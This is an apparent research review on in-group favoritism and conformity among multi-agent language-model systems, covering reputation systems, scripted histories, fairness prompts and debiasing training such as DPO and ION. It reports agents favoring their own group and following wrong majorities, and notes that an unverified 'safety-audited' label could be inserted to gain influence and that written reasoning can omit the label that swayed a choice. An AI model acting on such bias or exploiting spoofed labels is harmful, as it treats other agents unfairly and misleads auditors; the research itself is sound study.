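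### When a record outweighs a stereotype

Someone who knows nothing about a stranger except their group may use the group to guess how they will behave. Information about the individual should then gradually displace the stereotype. Statistics offers a standard for how quickly this should happen:

Estimate = (1 − w) × group average + w × individual's average, where w = n ÷ (n + k)

Here n is the number of observations of the individual, and k is the ratio of the random variance in one person's behavior to the variance between members of the group. The more erratic individuals are, the more observations it takes to learn about them.

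In an invented example, members of an agent's own group have given it 8 points on average and outsiders have given it 2. But A2, from its own group, always gives 1, while the outsider A5 always gives 9. With k = 2, a sensible agent would expect the following:

| Times observed | Weight on the record (w) | Expected from A2 | Expected from A5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 5.7 | 4.3 |
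| 2 | 0.50 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 2.4 | 7.6 |

After two encounters, the outsider is the better choice. If the groups are arbitrary and have no history, their averages should be the same, and the group label should not affect the estimate.

A record can fail to displace a stereotype because the observer forgets it, or interprets the same fact differently depending on the person's group, as the French employers seem to have done with gaps in candidates' employment. A record also can't correct a bias that doesn't depend on expectations. Tajfel's boys knew nothing about the individuals they were paying, but knowing more would have given those who simply wanted their own group to be ahead no reason to change their minds. And even when a record changes how people judge an individual, they may keep their view of the group, as they often do after contact.

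### Programs that built a good name with both sides

A good reputation with outsiders can also damage someone's reputation within their own group. Igwe and Durrheim (2024), in *Using artificial agents to nudge outgroup altruism and reduce ingroup favoritism*, had people play a game in two groups of four. In each round, every player gave one token to any player, and everyone saw who had given to whom. Some players were simple programs, not language models, but the participants believed everyone was human.

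In the first study, with 280 people, the programs always gave to a random member of the other group. People in that group reciprocated. But the programs' own teammates did not copy their generosity, and they gave the programs about a third less than they gave human teammates.

The second study, with 360 people, used adaptive programs that predicted which outsiders were likely to return a favor and gave to one of them. If a program found none, it gave to a teammate. About 70% of the programs' tokens still went to outsiders. Favoritism among the human players fell over 15 rounds but stayed high in games without programs. Teammates no longer withheld tokens from the programs, and participants rated the programs fairer and more human than the human players.

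Igwe and Durrheim conclude that an individual who favors outsiders needs a good reputation to weaken favoritism. That is plausible, but the second study also shortened the game and gave players more starting tokens, so comparing the two studies does not isolate the effect of reputation. In both studies, favoritism fell because people returned favors, not because they imitated the generous players. When only one group contained programs, the improvement came mainly from the other group, which had received the tokens. The programs changed how people responded to generosity without changing the norm in the programs' own group.

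### Scripted histories for AI agents

Chen used scripted logs, each covering ten rounds, to show that AI agents are more willing to imitate. Each agent then divided ten points between a familiar member of its own group and a familiar outsider, and could keep some for itself. The software hid the group labels but kept the familiar names, so agents could still tell the groups apart.

The table gives favoritism in points, with a negative number meaning that the agent favored the outsider.

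| What the agent had seen | 15 OpenAI models | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Polarized:** each group favored itself | 1.1 to 9.0 | 7.2 | 5.7 | 0.8 |
| **Egalitarian:** everyone split points evenly | 0.0 to 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| **Counter-norm:** its own group favored the other group | −9.0 to −0.8 | −5.4 | −5.9 | −3.2 |
| **Conflicting record:** groups were polarized, but this in-group member was stingy and this outsider generous | −8.9 to 4.3 | −0.2 | −4.8 | −4.0 |

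The first three rows show that the content of the history matters more than its length. After ten rounds of favoritism, GPT-5.6 Terra favored its own group by 9.0 points. The figure was 0.2 after ten even-handed rounds and −9.0 after ten rounds in which its group had favored the other side. The even-handed history is the one to aim for, because a history of favoring the other side only replaces one unequal treatment with another.

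Chen measured these scores with the labels hidden, so the egalitarian result does not show that a fair record would cancel the effect of a visible label. In many models, a visible label produces about two points of favoritism even without a history.

Two more scripts showed the agent either only its own past behavior or only that of others. Seeing only their own past favoritism made 13 of the 15 OpenAI models favor their group by 4.5 points or more. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, favored its group by just 0.2 points after seeing only its own record of favoritism, but by 5.0 after seeing only that of others. For most models, then, replacing the record of what other agents did is unlikely to prevent favoritism if the agent can still read a log of its own unfair decisions.

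### Group or individual?

In the last row of the table, the group's behavior conflicts with the individual's record. The in-group candidate had given the agent 0 to 2 points out of 10 every time, and the outsider had given it 8 to 10. Eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models favored the outsider, by 1.3 to 8.9 points. The other four, GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.4 mini, still favored their own group.

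Chen describes these four as the smallest models and suggests that they can't keep track of individuals. To side with the outsider, a model has to pick out a few lines about two particular agents from a log in which nearly every other agent favors its own side. The group pattern is easier to notice because it recurs throughout. This explanation is reasonable, but Chen did not test it directly, and a small model might retain the individual's record but give it less weight. Size may not fully explain the result either, because o4-mini, a reasoning model, favored the outsider by 4.2 points.

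Group labels also weaken the effect of individual records. When Chen showed the labels in this test, GPT-4.1 went from favoring the outsider by 1.6 points to favoring its own group by 0.5, and GPT-4o went from favoring the outsider by 1.3 points to favoring its own group by 1.4. A developer who wants agents to rely on individual records should therefore hide the labels too. Printing a short summary of each agent's record beside its name might also help weaker models, since they would not have to reconstruct the record from the log.

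The agent may have sided with the generous outsider to return a favor rather than to be fair, since the outsider had been generous to the agent itself. An agent that rewards whoever has been kind to it could still neglect a competent stranger.

Claude Opus 5.5 gave outsiders more when its own group had done so, and it repaid the generous outsider, but it barely copied favoritism toward its own group. Every other model except GPT-4.1 nano copied such favoritism by more than five points. Opus would therefore probably spread bias less than Sonnet or Astra would among agents that already favor their own group.

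### What repairs a betrayal

Another of Chen's experiments shows how strongly agents respond to a signal from their group. After ten real rounds, scripts described five more in which two members of the agent's own group targeted it while the rest went along. Round 16 varied: the two members apologized, the two returned the points, the rest of the group publicly reprimanded them, or nothing happened. Neutral rounds followed until round 30.

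Chen measured attachment by asking agents how strongly they identified with each group and subtracting one answer from the other, which gives a scale from −6 to +6. The table shows these scores at round 30, along with how many points Terra favored its own group by.

| Response to the betrayal | GPT-4.1, attachment | Astra, attachment | Terra, attachment | Terra, favoritism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
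| None | −2.1 | −3.2 | −1.3 | 2.3 |
| Apology | −0.9 | −2.1 | −0.1 | 6.1 |
| Points returned | −0.9 | −2.0 | 0.3 | 6.9 |
| Reprimand by the group | 0.3 | −0.9 | 1.6 | 9.3 |

The reprimand worked best on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models. It also restored attachment in the three Claude models. On the stronger models, victims still gave the two offenders about 0 of 10 points, whatever the response to the offense had been.

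The reprimand repaired the agent's attachment to its own group, but it also increased bias. Terra's favoritism rose from 2.3 points without any response to 9.3 with a reprimand. The experiment shows that a public signal from the group can change how agents treat others, but it doesn't support using reprimands to reduce bias.

The same force might work in the other direction if a group reprimanded a member for treating outsiders unfairly. Munger's experiment tested roughly this with people. Nobody has tried it with AI agents, but some of Chen's results are encouraging because what some agents treated as deserving punishment depended partly on what their group said about it. When an agent's group excused a member who had cheated, agents on GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and o3 became much less likely to give up a point to disavow the cheater.

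### Reputation systems

If individual records can override group membership, giving agents better records may help. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a reputation system for AI agents in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, though they did so to get self-interested agents to help one another even when they would never meet again, rather than to reduce bias. In their main game, a donor can pay a cost to give a stranger a larger benefit. The recipient then posts a public message about what the donor did, and the donor becomes a recipient in the next round.

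If agents help only those with a good name, a donor who pays c now can expect to receive b in the next round. Giving is therefore worthwhile when

γ × b ≥ c, or γ ≥ c ÷ b

where γ is how much the agent values a point in the next round compared with a point now. If giving costs 1 point and brings the recipient 3, γ must be at least one third. The game must also have no known final round, because nobody has a reason to protect a reputation that is about to become useless. Even then, cooperation is only one stable outcome. If everyone ignores the messages and refuses to give, no single agent gains by being generous.

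In experiments with eight models, public gossip consistently increased cooperation, and agents gradually shut out those who never gave. Written judgments worked better than good-or-bad marks. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025), a study of multi-agent systems (MASs), also found that agents with a reputation system chose reputable partners and kept cooperating in three scenarios. Zhu and colleagues point out that this earlier system included some altruistic agents from the start.

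Neither study divided agents into competing groups, so neither shows that reputation reduces intergroup bias. Gossip could make that bias worse. If Blue agents describe the same behavior more harshly when a Gold agent does it, readers will see a poor individual record and have no way to tell that group bias produced it. A safer system would record facts that software can check, such as whether an agent delivered its work on time, and use opinions sparingly.

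### Evidence grades

The evidence in people is weak. Dozens of randomized studies of peer influence found small average improvements, but the field experiments that measured behavior had conflicting results. The Twitter reprimand worked in a small sample, the soccer email backfired, and the Rwandan study of stereo discussions did not measure how people treated another group. Igwe and Durrheim's studies suggest that individual reputations can help, mostly among people who benefit from someone's generosity.

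The evidence for AI agents is moderate. Chen's study covers eighteen models from two developers and measures decisions in which the agent could have kept the points. But it is a single study, and it tested agents immediately after a scripted history, so we don't know how long an even-handed norm would last once they were free to depart from it.

### Starting an even-handed norm

The most direct way to establish the norm is for the orchestrator to require equal treatment in the first few rounds, for example by assigning work in rotation, and then let agents choose for themselves. Their logs would then contain real fair decisions, which avoids the risks of an invented history. Astra and Sonnet 5.5 create such a record without this intervention because they begin by splitting points evenly.

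How long this period should last probably depends on the model. In societies without scripts, history took five rounds to reach nearly its full effect on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol and o4-mini, and two rounds on Terra and Luna. Its effect on GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 was still growing after ten or more rounds. Those histories mostly contained favoritism, and an even-handed norm might affect agents at a different speed.

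A single generous act is unlikely to be enough, because it seems to change only the individual's reputation, and a norm requires repeated behavior. In one of Chen's scripts, a member of the agent's group won a tournament and shared the prize with the group. Agents treated that member differently, but agents on all except the two smallest models gave the rest of the group almost exactly what they had given before.

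A search found no experiment with language models that varied the share of even-handed agents in a society. In Chen's egalitarian script, all the agents were even-handed. The studies of people offer only rough guidance. In the school experiment, seed groups of 20 to 32 students, about 5% to 7% of an average school, had a stronger effect when they included students many others paid attention to. But in some of Igwe and Durrheim's games, half of a group favored outsiders and the other half still did not imitate them. Until someone runs the experiment with AI agents, it is safer to assume that most of them have to behave fairly. If only some can, they should be the ones whose decisions appear most often in other agents' logs, such as a planner that assigns work to everyone.

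If the first rounds go badly, waiting may not help. In the repair experiment, most models were about as detached from their group after 15 neutral rounds as they were right after the betrayal. Favoritism could be just as persistent, since every biased decision gives agents another example to copy.

A developer who notices favoritism early could restart the society with empty logs, new names and no visible labels, then require equal treatment for the first rounds. The orchestrator could still carry over each agent's test scores and reliability figures, but not the gossip or the record of who favored whom.

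## Do instructions and step-by-step reasoning reduce bias?

Asking a model to reason before it answers makes it much less likely to copy its own group's mistakes. Telling it to ignore who is speaking also seems to help. But both findings come from quiz questions. A search found no test of either method on agents that divide resources after a shared history.

### Seven peers who agree on a wrong answer

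Soffer and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning on 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Their nine sets of questions covered science, logical deduction and comparing the lengths of lines drawn in text. They scripted all seven peers to give the same wrong answer, and counted only questions the model had answered correctly alone.

The peers were grouped in one of three ways: by arbitrary color, as AI systems or humans, or as members of the model's own family or GPT. Depending on the version of the prompt, the model had to either give only the letter of its answer or explain its reasoning first. The table shows how often models switched to the wrong answer, averaged over the three kinds of group.

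| Who gave the wrong answer | Answer only | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Peers with no group labels | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| In-group peers | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Out-group peers | 7.6% | 5.6% |
| **In-group minus out-group (before rounding)** | **9.1 points** | **2.4 points** |

Step-by-step reasoning halved conformity to unlabeled peers, but a model can conform less without becoming less biased. For example, a model that became more skeptical of everyone might follow in-group peers 12% of the time and out-group peers 3% of the time, which would still leave a gap of 9 points.

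In this experiment the bias did fall. If reasoning had simply halved conformity to every majority, the gap would have shrunk to about 4.6 points, but it shrank to 2.4. By this estimate, about two-thirds of the improvement came from the models following peers less and one-third from treating the groups more alike.

Soffer and colleagues conclude that reasoning neutralizes the group effects, because with reasoning neither group's figure differed significantly from the one for unlabeled peers. That is too strong. The in-group raised conformity by 1.3 points and the out-group lowered it by 1.1. Each shift could be chance, but the direct comparison between the two groups is still clearly significant (p = 0.001). The remaining gap also depended on the kind of group:

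| Kind of group | Gap, answer only | Gap, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary colors | 12.2 points | 3.2 points |
| AI or human | 5.6 points | 0.8 points |
| Own model family or GPT | 9.5 points | 3.3 points |

Only the gap between AI and human peers became too small to distinguish from zero. That gap was also the smallest to begin with, because models did not significantly discount a human majority.

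### A correct ally can make matters worse

In Solomon Asch's experiments on conformity in the 1950s, people went along with a wrong majority about 32% of the time, but only 5.5% of the time if one other person gave the right answer. Soffer and colleagues also had one of the seven peers answer correctly.

When that ally came from the out-group and the other six peers from the in-group, conformity to the wrong answer rose from 16.7% to 21.4%, even though the model had just seen the correct answer and faced a smaller majority. An in-group ally against an out-group majority lowered conformity from 7.6% to 5.2%. An ally from the majority's own group made little difference. Perhaps a mixed panel makes the boundary between groups more noticeable.

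In the experiment, a correct human ally raised agents' conformity to a wrong AI majority from 17.4% to 20.0%. Step-by-step reasoning removed this increase on average, although a small one remained for the color groups. If several AI reviewers approve a faulty change and one human correctly objects, the objection could push an agent toward the AI reviewers.

### Safety labels leave the bias in place

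Soffer and colleagues told models that some peers were "safety-aligned" or "safety-audited" and others were not, and varied the model's own status. A developer might hope that such signs of trustworthiness would replace group loyalty. The models did not use step-by-step reasoning in these tests.

| Wrong majority | Model has the same status | Model has the other status | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled as safe | 23.5% | 18.9% | 4.6 points |
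| Labeled as not certified safe | 11.8% | 2.9% | 8.9 points |

The safety label had a larger effect than group membership, but models still favored peers who shared their status. The label also made correct dissenters less useful, with conformity reaching 35.8% when a model and a wrong majority had the label and the one correct peer did not. Because the label was an unverified sentence in the prompt, any agent able to add that sentence could gain influence.

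### Where reasoning may not help

Reasoning probably helps with quiz questions because it gives the model evidence of its own. Models conformed most on the tasks that were hardest for them, and reasoning made the tasks easier. Dividing points between two strangers is different because there is no correct answer to work out.

The results for models trained to reason before answering are less encouraging. When Chen let agents keep points, history added 7.2 points of favoritism in o3 and 5.7 in o4-mini, compared with 4.8 in GPT-4.1, which is not trained to reason first. The models differ in other respects, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning, but it shows that a model can reason and still strongly favor its group. Reasoning about a log full of favoritism might even make the pattern easier to follow.

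Reasoning also uses more tokens, so developers often limit it, and it can make a model reject correct answers from its peers as well as wrong ones. A model's written reasoning may omit the group label that influenced its choice, so an auditor cannot rule out bias by reading it.

### Telling agents to ignore who is speaking

A search found one experiment in which agents were directly told to disregard identity when judging one another's answers. In that study, by Lei and colleagues, agents saw answers from one peer with a similar persona and one with a different persona. The table gives results for the most dissimilar pairs of peers on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test.

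| Model | Extra adoption of the similar peer's error | Accuracy, both peers wrong | Accuracy, only the dissimilar peer right | Accuracy, only the similar peer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20.8 points | 52.8% | 58.0% | 87.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20.3 points | 61.5% | 60.2% | 86.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 35.5 points | 28.1% | 49.8% | 86.1% |

A correct answer from a dissimilar peer barely helped GPT-4o and did not help DeepSeek-V3. The personas covered many occupations, so differences in expertise should mostly cancel out, even though an agent playing an engineer might reasonably trust a data scientist over an artist on a technical question. The bias was stronger in subjects where GPT-4o was less accurate (a correlation of −0.70 across 57 subjects).

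Lei and colleagues then tried three changes to the prompt:

- **Identity-blind instruction:** the agent should judge each answer on its correctness, "not on who said it".
- **Counterfactual reasoning:** the agent lists reasons why each peer might be wrong, then reasons why each might be right, and then decides.
- **Imagined advisers:** the agent writes what a neutral logician and a skeptic would say, and then decides.

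All three reduced the bias, and the plain instruction worked best. Soffer and colleagues found that reasoning helped, but they tested a different kind. Their models could work on the question itself, while the counterfactual prompt made agents argue for each peer's answer, including the wrong ones.

The test is encouraging but narrow. It used only GPT-4o and MMLU-Pro, and the written results give the ranking of the three prompts but not how much bias remained. The instruction also named the specific bias the experiment measured, and the prompt repeated the instruction just before the agent answered. A general request for fairness, given once at the start of a long task, might reduce bias much less.

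Related instructions have had mixed results. In the study by Dong and colleagues, telling GPT-4o not to discriminate reduced its political bias by only about a quarter. Lee's prompt that explicitly described competition between groups weakened the bias in most models, so even the direction of an instruction's effect can be hard to predict.

### Fairness instructions in hiring

Researchers have tested fairness instructions more often on models that screen job applicants. These studies concern bias between groups of people, so they are only indirect evidence about bias among agents, but they show what can happen when an instruction competes with other information in a prompt.

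*On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025) added sentences about fairness to hiring and university admissions prompts for Gemma and LLaMA models. The sentences did not make the decisions fair. One, "Do not discriminate against applicants based on race, gender, or religion", raised a bias score in hiring by 137%, from 8.55 to about 20.

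In simple tests in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), four anti-bias instructions reduced bias to nearly zero in every model. The bias returned when the researchers added realistic context, such as the hiring company's name. Interview rates then differed by up to 15%, depending on the model, the context and the instruction.

In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), five models favored women when assessing Japanese résumés, and an explicit instruction to be fair did not overcome this preference. The study attributes this to the applicants' names, which still revealed their gender. Similarly, when a developer asks an agent to ignore a group label, the label remains in the agent's prompt.

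### Telling people to be unbiased

The evidence from people is no more reassuring. The Norwegian soccer email, which was close to a bare instruction, increased discrimination. Anti-bias education and diversity training involve more than an instruction, but their average effects were small in the largest studies that Paluck and colleagues reviewed.

Repeating an instruction in an agent's prompt at every decision would keep the agent from forgetting it, but would not help if the instruction has no effect or the wrong effect.

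### How much depends on wording

Chen wrote four versions of the point-sharing task: the original, one in plain prose, one compressed into a list of fields, and one that said "team" instead of "group". The results differed considerably between versions, even though none of them asked agents to be fair.

The label effect varied by 3 to 5 points across the four versions when agents could not keep points, but typically by only 1.2 points when they could. The history effect varied by 2 points or less on only seven of the fifteen OpenAI models. In GPT-4o, it fell from 2.45 points with the original wording to 0.58 in plain prose. Chen therefore gives the effect sizes a margin of about 2 points in either direction.

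Suppose a developer adds "treat both teams equally" to a prompt and favoritism falls from 5 points to 3. Rewriting the task without mentioning fairness might have caused the same drop. The developer would need to see a similar drop under several wordings of the prompt before crediting the instruction. Even then, the benefit could disappear when someone else rewrites the task or adds company background to the prompt, as happened in the hiring tests.

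Changing what agents had seen gave a more dependable result. A history of favoring the other group reversed the bias under both wordings that Chen tried, which suggests that changing only the instructions is a more fragile fix than also changing the agents' record of past behavior. The decisive test would give agents a log full of favoritism and tell them to treat both groups equally, but a search found no study that did this.

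### Evidence grades

The evidence that instructions reduce bias in people is weak, because the field trial closest to a bare instruction backfired and the broader programs had small or uncertain effects.

The evidence for AI agents is also weak. Reasoning has better support than instructions, since Soffer and colleagues found less bias with reasoning across 12 models. But the models' peers followed a script, each test lasted one round, and the models were not among the strongest of 2026. The support for instructions comes from one model on one benchmark, and the hiring studies give reasons to doubt that the result would carry over to realistic work.

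### Using prompts without relying on them

An identity-blind instruction takes almost no effort to add, so it is worth trying if the developer measures its effect. It should name the decision and the information to ignore, such as "judge this answer by its evidence, not by the team that sent it". Step-by-step reasoning is most useful when agents check facts or review one another's work. A developer who turns it off to save money should test for bias again.

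For questions with a correct answer, Soffer and colleagues recommend having every agent commit to an answer before it sees anyone else's. The software can then combine these answers before discussion begins. Whatever an agent's instructions say, group labels cannot affect its first answer if it has not yet seen its peers.

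## Can training reduce bias?

Training can make a language model write more evenly about "us" and "them", but nobody has shown that it makes AI agents treat other groups more fairly. Similarly, in research on people, many interventions improved scores on tests of unconscious bias, but few had any proven effect on behavior.

### Bias training in people

Implicit bias is an automatic association that people may have without endorsing it, such as a quicker link between white faces and pleasant words. Psychologists usually measure it with the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which times people as they sort words and faces.

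In 2014, Calvin Lai and colleagues compared 17 ways to reduce implicit racial bias. Eight reduced the preference for white over Black people among non-Black participants, according to *The use of virtual reality in studying prejudice and its reduction*. The most effective included showing people examples that contradicted the stereotype and teaching them strategies to override it. None of the 17 consistently changed people's stated preferences. In 2016, the team tested nine interventions over a longer period. All nine worked immediately, but *Eliminating Explicit and Implicit Biases in Health Care* reports that the effects lasted only several hours to days.

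Patrick Forscher and colleagues pooled nearly 500 studies in 2019 and found that changes in implicit bias did not carry over to behavior. *A Brief Online Implicit Bias Intervention for School Mental Health Clinicians* reports that most of the research has used one-time laboratory procedures with short-lived effects. The Implicit Association Test may be part of the problem. *Twenty Years After Implicit Association Test* concludes that the test predicts behavior only weakly and adds almost nothing to what people report about themselves.

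There is little good evidence on workplace training. *Initial evaluation of an intervention to address provider implicit bias* reports a small pilot with clinicians who treat children with sickle cell disease. Before the training, 29 of 36 participants showed a pro-white bias toward adult faces, and three months later 28 did. For children's faces, the number fell from 34 to 29, but the number with a strong bias rose from 9 to 11. The two large experiments on diversity training that Paluck and colleagues reviewed also found little effect on average.

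Fading is less of a concern for AI models, because a model's weights don't change until someone retrains it. The gap between test scores and behavior matters just as much, since a model can also learn to do well on a test without acting differently elsewhere.

### Three ways to train a model

Developers can try to reduce bias at different stages of training:

- **Filtering the data:** they remove sentences such as "Gold agents always cheat us" before the model learns from the text.
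- **Fine-tuning on chosen examples:** they show the model a Blue agent dividing ten points between a Blue stranger and a Gold stranger, with the answer "5 each".
- **Direct preference optimization (DPO):** they show the model two answers to the same request, marking "5 each" as preferred and "9 for Blue, 1 for Gold" as rejected.

DPO compares the model with a copy from before the training. For each pair of answers, it tries to increase this margin:

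Margin = ln(new ÷ old probability of the preferred answer) − ln(new ÷ old probability of the rejected answer)

Suppose that before training, an agent gives the even answer 30% of the time and the 9–1 answer 60% of the time. If training changes these figures to 60% and 20%, the margin is ln(2) − ln(1/3) ≈ 1.8. The calculation covers only the situations in the training pairs, so an agent that learns to split points evenly between strangers might still favor its own group when it chooses whose advice to follow.

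### Sentences about "us" and "them"

The broadest evidence on training comes from Hu and colleagues, who had each of 77 models write 2,000 sentences beginning with "We are" or "They are". A separate program classified each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. The table shows how much higher the odds were of a positive sentence after "We are" and of a negative sentence after "They are".

| Source of the sentences | "We are": odds of positive | "They are": odds of negative |
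|---|---|---|
| Human text from the web | +68% | +70% |
| 56 models given only the opening words | +93% | +115% |
| GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ models | +86% | +83% |
| The same models after training on partisan posts | +361% | +550% |

The last two rows show the effect of fine-tuning models on Twitter posts by American Republicans and Democrats. If 20% of a model's "We are" sentences were negative, these odds would mean that about 31% of its "They are" sentences were negative before fine-tuning and 62% after.

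Hu and colleagues then repeated the partisan training on the smallest GPT-2 model after removing positive sentences about "we", negative sentences about "they", or both. Removing half of the targeted sentences reduced the bias only slightly. Removing all sentences of both kinds lowered the bias to about the level of the original GPT-2 or below, and the preference for "we" almost disappeared.

This experiment shows that the choice of training text can cause or prevent biased writing. However, filtering mostly prevented the harm that partisan posts would otherwise have done, and it worked only when it was nearly complete. The researchers also removed the same kind of sentence they later counted, so the result does not show that the model became fairer in other ways.

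Models trained to follow instructions or match human preferences were usually less biased than base models, which have only learned to predict text. But many of the trained models needed a longer prompt because they could not respond properly to two words alone. Among the few models that could handle both prompts, the longer one reduced bias in some and increased it in another. Part of the apparent benefit of training may therefore come from the longer prompt.

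### The ION method

Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025), in *Us-vs-Them bias in Large Language Models*, tried to remove the bias with Ingroup-Outgroup Neutralization (ION). They began with 3,000 biased sentences, half about "we" and half about "they". For each one, GPT-4.1 wrote a moral judgment, and a model then rewrote that judgment to consider several perspectives. The researchers fine-tuned three older open models on the neutral judgments, then used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train them to produce those judgments rather than the biased ones.

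GPT-4.1 rated the models' sentences from 0 to 100 for favoritism toward "us" or hostility toward "them":

| Model | "We are", before | "We are", after | "They are", before | "They are", after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 64.1 | 22.6 | 75.4 | 18.4 |
| GPT-2 | 68.7 | 21.4 | 65.7 | 24.7 |
| Gemma 2 | 64.5 | 20.0 | 56.7 | 27.3 |

These reductions are much larger than those from adding examples to the prompt. Three examples lowered LLaMA's scores only to 49.9 and 59.9. Fine-tuning and DPO each lowered scores on their own, but combining them gave the lowest scores.

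The paper's headline claim is that ION reduced "sentiment divergence by up to 69%", but some of the reductions in its own figures are larger. The "We are" score fell by 69% in two models, but LLaMA's "They are" score fell by 76%. The gap in average word happiness between "We are" and "They are" sentences fell from 0.47 to 0.05, almost 90%. That comparison is uncertain because the paper first reports the 0.47 for a different set of five models.

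Using GPT-4.1 as the judge is a more serious problem. GPT-4.1 also selected the biased sentences and wrote the judgments the training data was based on, so the models may partly have learned to write text that GPT-4.1 rates as neutral. Its ratings differed from human ratings by an average of 12.6 points, too little to explain drops of 29 to 57 points, but human ratings of the trained models would be more convincing.

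The improvement also depended on the prompt. When the trained LLaMA model played a conservative, its "They are" score was 35.5, almost twice as high as without an assigned identity. This was still far below the untrained model's 95.6 in the same role.

*Localized, unstable, and entangled*, a follow-up by the same group, examined what ION changed inside the models. In the smallest GPT-2, 98% of the 300 connections most involved in the bias were the same before and after training, but in Llama 3 8B, none of the top connections for positive sentences about "we" stayed the same. Such changes don't prove that the bias was reduced, because training Llama 2 on Shakespeare's works, which are unrelated to the test, replaced 98% of the corresponding connections.

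### From fairer sentences to fairer treatment

Neither Hu and colleagues nor Prama and colleagues tested how a model treats other agents. A search found no study that trained a model to write less biased text and then checked whether the model divided resources or chose partners more fairly. Raj and colleagues fine-tuned models on simulated contact, but this also changed only the text the models produced.

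Training a model to write more fairly may not make it treat other groups more fairly. Training models to follow instructions seems to reduce hostile writing, but all six models in Lee's simulations had this training and still favored their own group. Lee did not test the models without it, so the simulations don't show whether it affected their bias.

*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) compared how the open model OLMo 3 judged an action with what it chose to do. Before its later training, the model gave the wrong option an average of 4 percentage points more probability when choosing than when judging. The model also had a gap after that training, but the two stages are hard to compare because their prompt formats differed. The gap is small and the scenarios did not involve groups, but the result is a reason to test a model's actions directly rather than infer them from its judgments.

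Researchers have not yet run the simple experiment of training a model with ION, placing the original and trained versions in separate societies, and comparing how they divide points they could keep.

### Training with varied partners

A developer could also use reinforcement learning to train how agents treat others. In this method, a model tries different actions and learns to repeat those that earn a reward. An agent rewarded only for working well with partners from many model families might learn to judge each partner by its work.

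A search found no study that tested whether training reduces intergroup bias among AI agents. The closest work trains agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners. *PopGen* (2026) uses a language model to describe a wide range of behaviors and turn them into programs that act as training partners. In all four environments tested, agents trained with these programs cooperated better with new partners than agents trained by earlier methods. Their worst results also improved. But every partner was synthetic, and the results in the excerpt reviewed are about cooperation, not favoritism toward a group.

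Varied partners would not be enough to reduce bias if the reward depended only on success. Suppose two Blue partners complete 90% and 50% of their jobs, and two Gold partners have the same records. An agent that always picks a partner with the better record succeeds 90% of the time, while one that picks randomly between the Blue partners succeeds 70% of the time, so choosing by record brings more reward than choosing by label. If the agent cannot see the records, it succeeds 70% of the time whether it picks only Blue partners or picks from all four at random, so the reward does not discourage bias.

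The developer could penalize an agent for favoring a group when the candidates are otherwise equal. Shuffling the labels during training would also be important. Otherwise, if Qwen partners happened to perform better than the rest, an agent could learn to prefer the name "Qwen" and keep doing so after the difference disappeared.

### Are the newest models fair because of training?

GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 split points almost evenly by default. Training could explain this, but Chen tested only the finished models, so the results don't show whether it does. The models may have learned a general rule of fairness, a habit of dividing things in half, or the expected answer to a famous experiment.

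Another claim about the effects of training is equally uncertain. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training rewards deference to people, which would explain why models do not discount a human majority. But they also suggest that models may treat unlabeled participants as human, in which case the label "human" would change little.

Ordinary training after the base stage does not always reduce bias. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) measured stereotypes about people in a small OLMo 2 model, using a test where 0.5 means no preference for the stereotype. The score was 0.591 after fine-tuning, 0.599 after DPO and 0.594 after 1,200 steps of reinforcement learning. This was a test of stereotypes in one small model, so we can infer little from it about how Astra came to divide points evenly.

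Researchers could get better evidence by giving the same point-sharing task to saved versions of one model from successive stages of training. If even splits appeared only after a particular stage, that stage would be the likely cause. *Coopshift* (2026) uses this design for cooperation games, with 21 versions from seven lines of open models. To learn which training examples mattered, researchers would need to train several copies of the model on different data. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) does something similar for values, varying the training methods and the mix of examples. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could run such tests on Astra and the Claude models, because the weights are not public.

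A model that splits evenly at the start, for whatever reason, can still show favoritism later. Astra and Sonnet 5.5 stopped splitting evenly after seeing a scripted history of favoritism, and a developer who tested them only as new agents with no history would miss this. Opus 5.5 also split evenly at first, but it mostly resisted the same history. It is unclear whether training made it more resistant.

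### Evidence grades

The evidence that training reduces bias in people is weak. Many experiments changed scores on implicit tests, but the changes usually faded, and behavior did not reliably change.

The evidence for AI agents is also weak. Hu et al. and Prama et al. both reduced biased writing through training, but they used older models and measured only text. Their results are a good reason to test training on agents before relying on it.

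### Teaching fairness without blindness

If a developer trains an agent only on even splits, the agent may show less favoritism but make worse decisions overall, because it has learned to ignore real differences. It could give half of the urgent jobs to an agent that fails most of them, or give equal weight to a careful reviewer and a careless one.

A model can be even-handed between groups and still respond to how individuals behave. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 barely reacted to a group label alone, but they still favored a generous outsider over a stingy member of their own group. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) proposes having agents explicitly estimate each partner's abilities, which would give them a better basis for judging partners than a group label.

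Training examples should therefore include cases in which equal treatment is wrong. A set of DPO pairs might look like this:

| What the agent sees | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| A Blue and a Gold stranger, with no records | 5 points each | 9 for Blue, 1 for Gold |
| The same strangers, after a log in which each group favors itself | 5 points each | 9 for Blue, 1 for Gold |
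| Gold completed 9 of 10 jobs and Blue 4 of 10; one urgent job remains | Give it to Gold | Choose by coin flip |
| The same records with the labels exchanged | Give it to Blue | Choose by coin flip |

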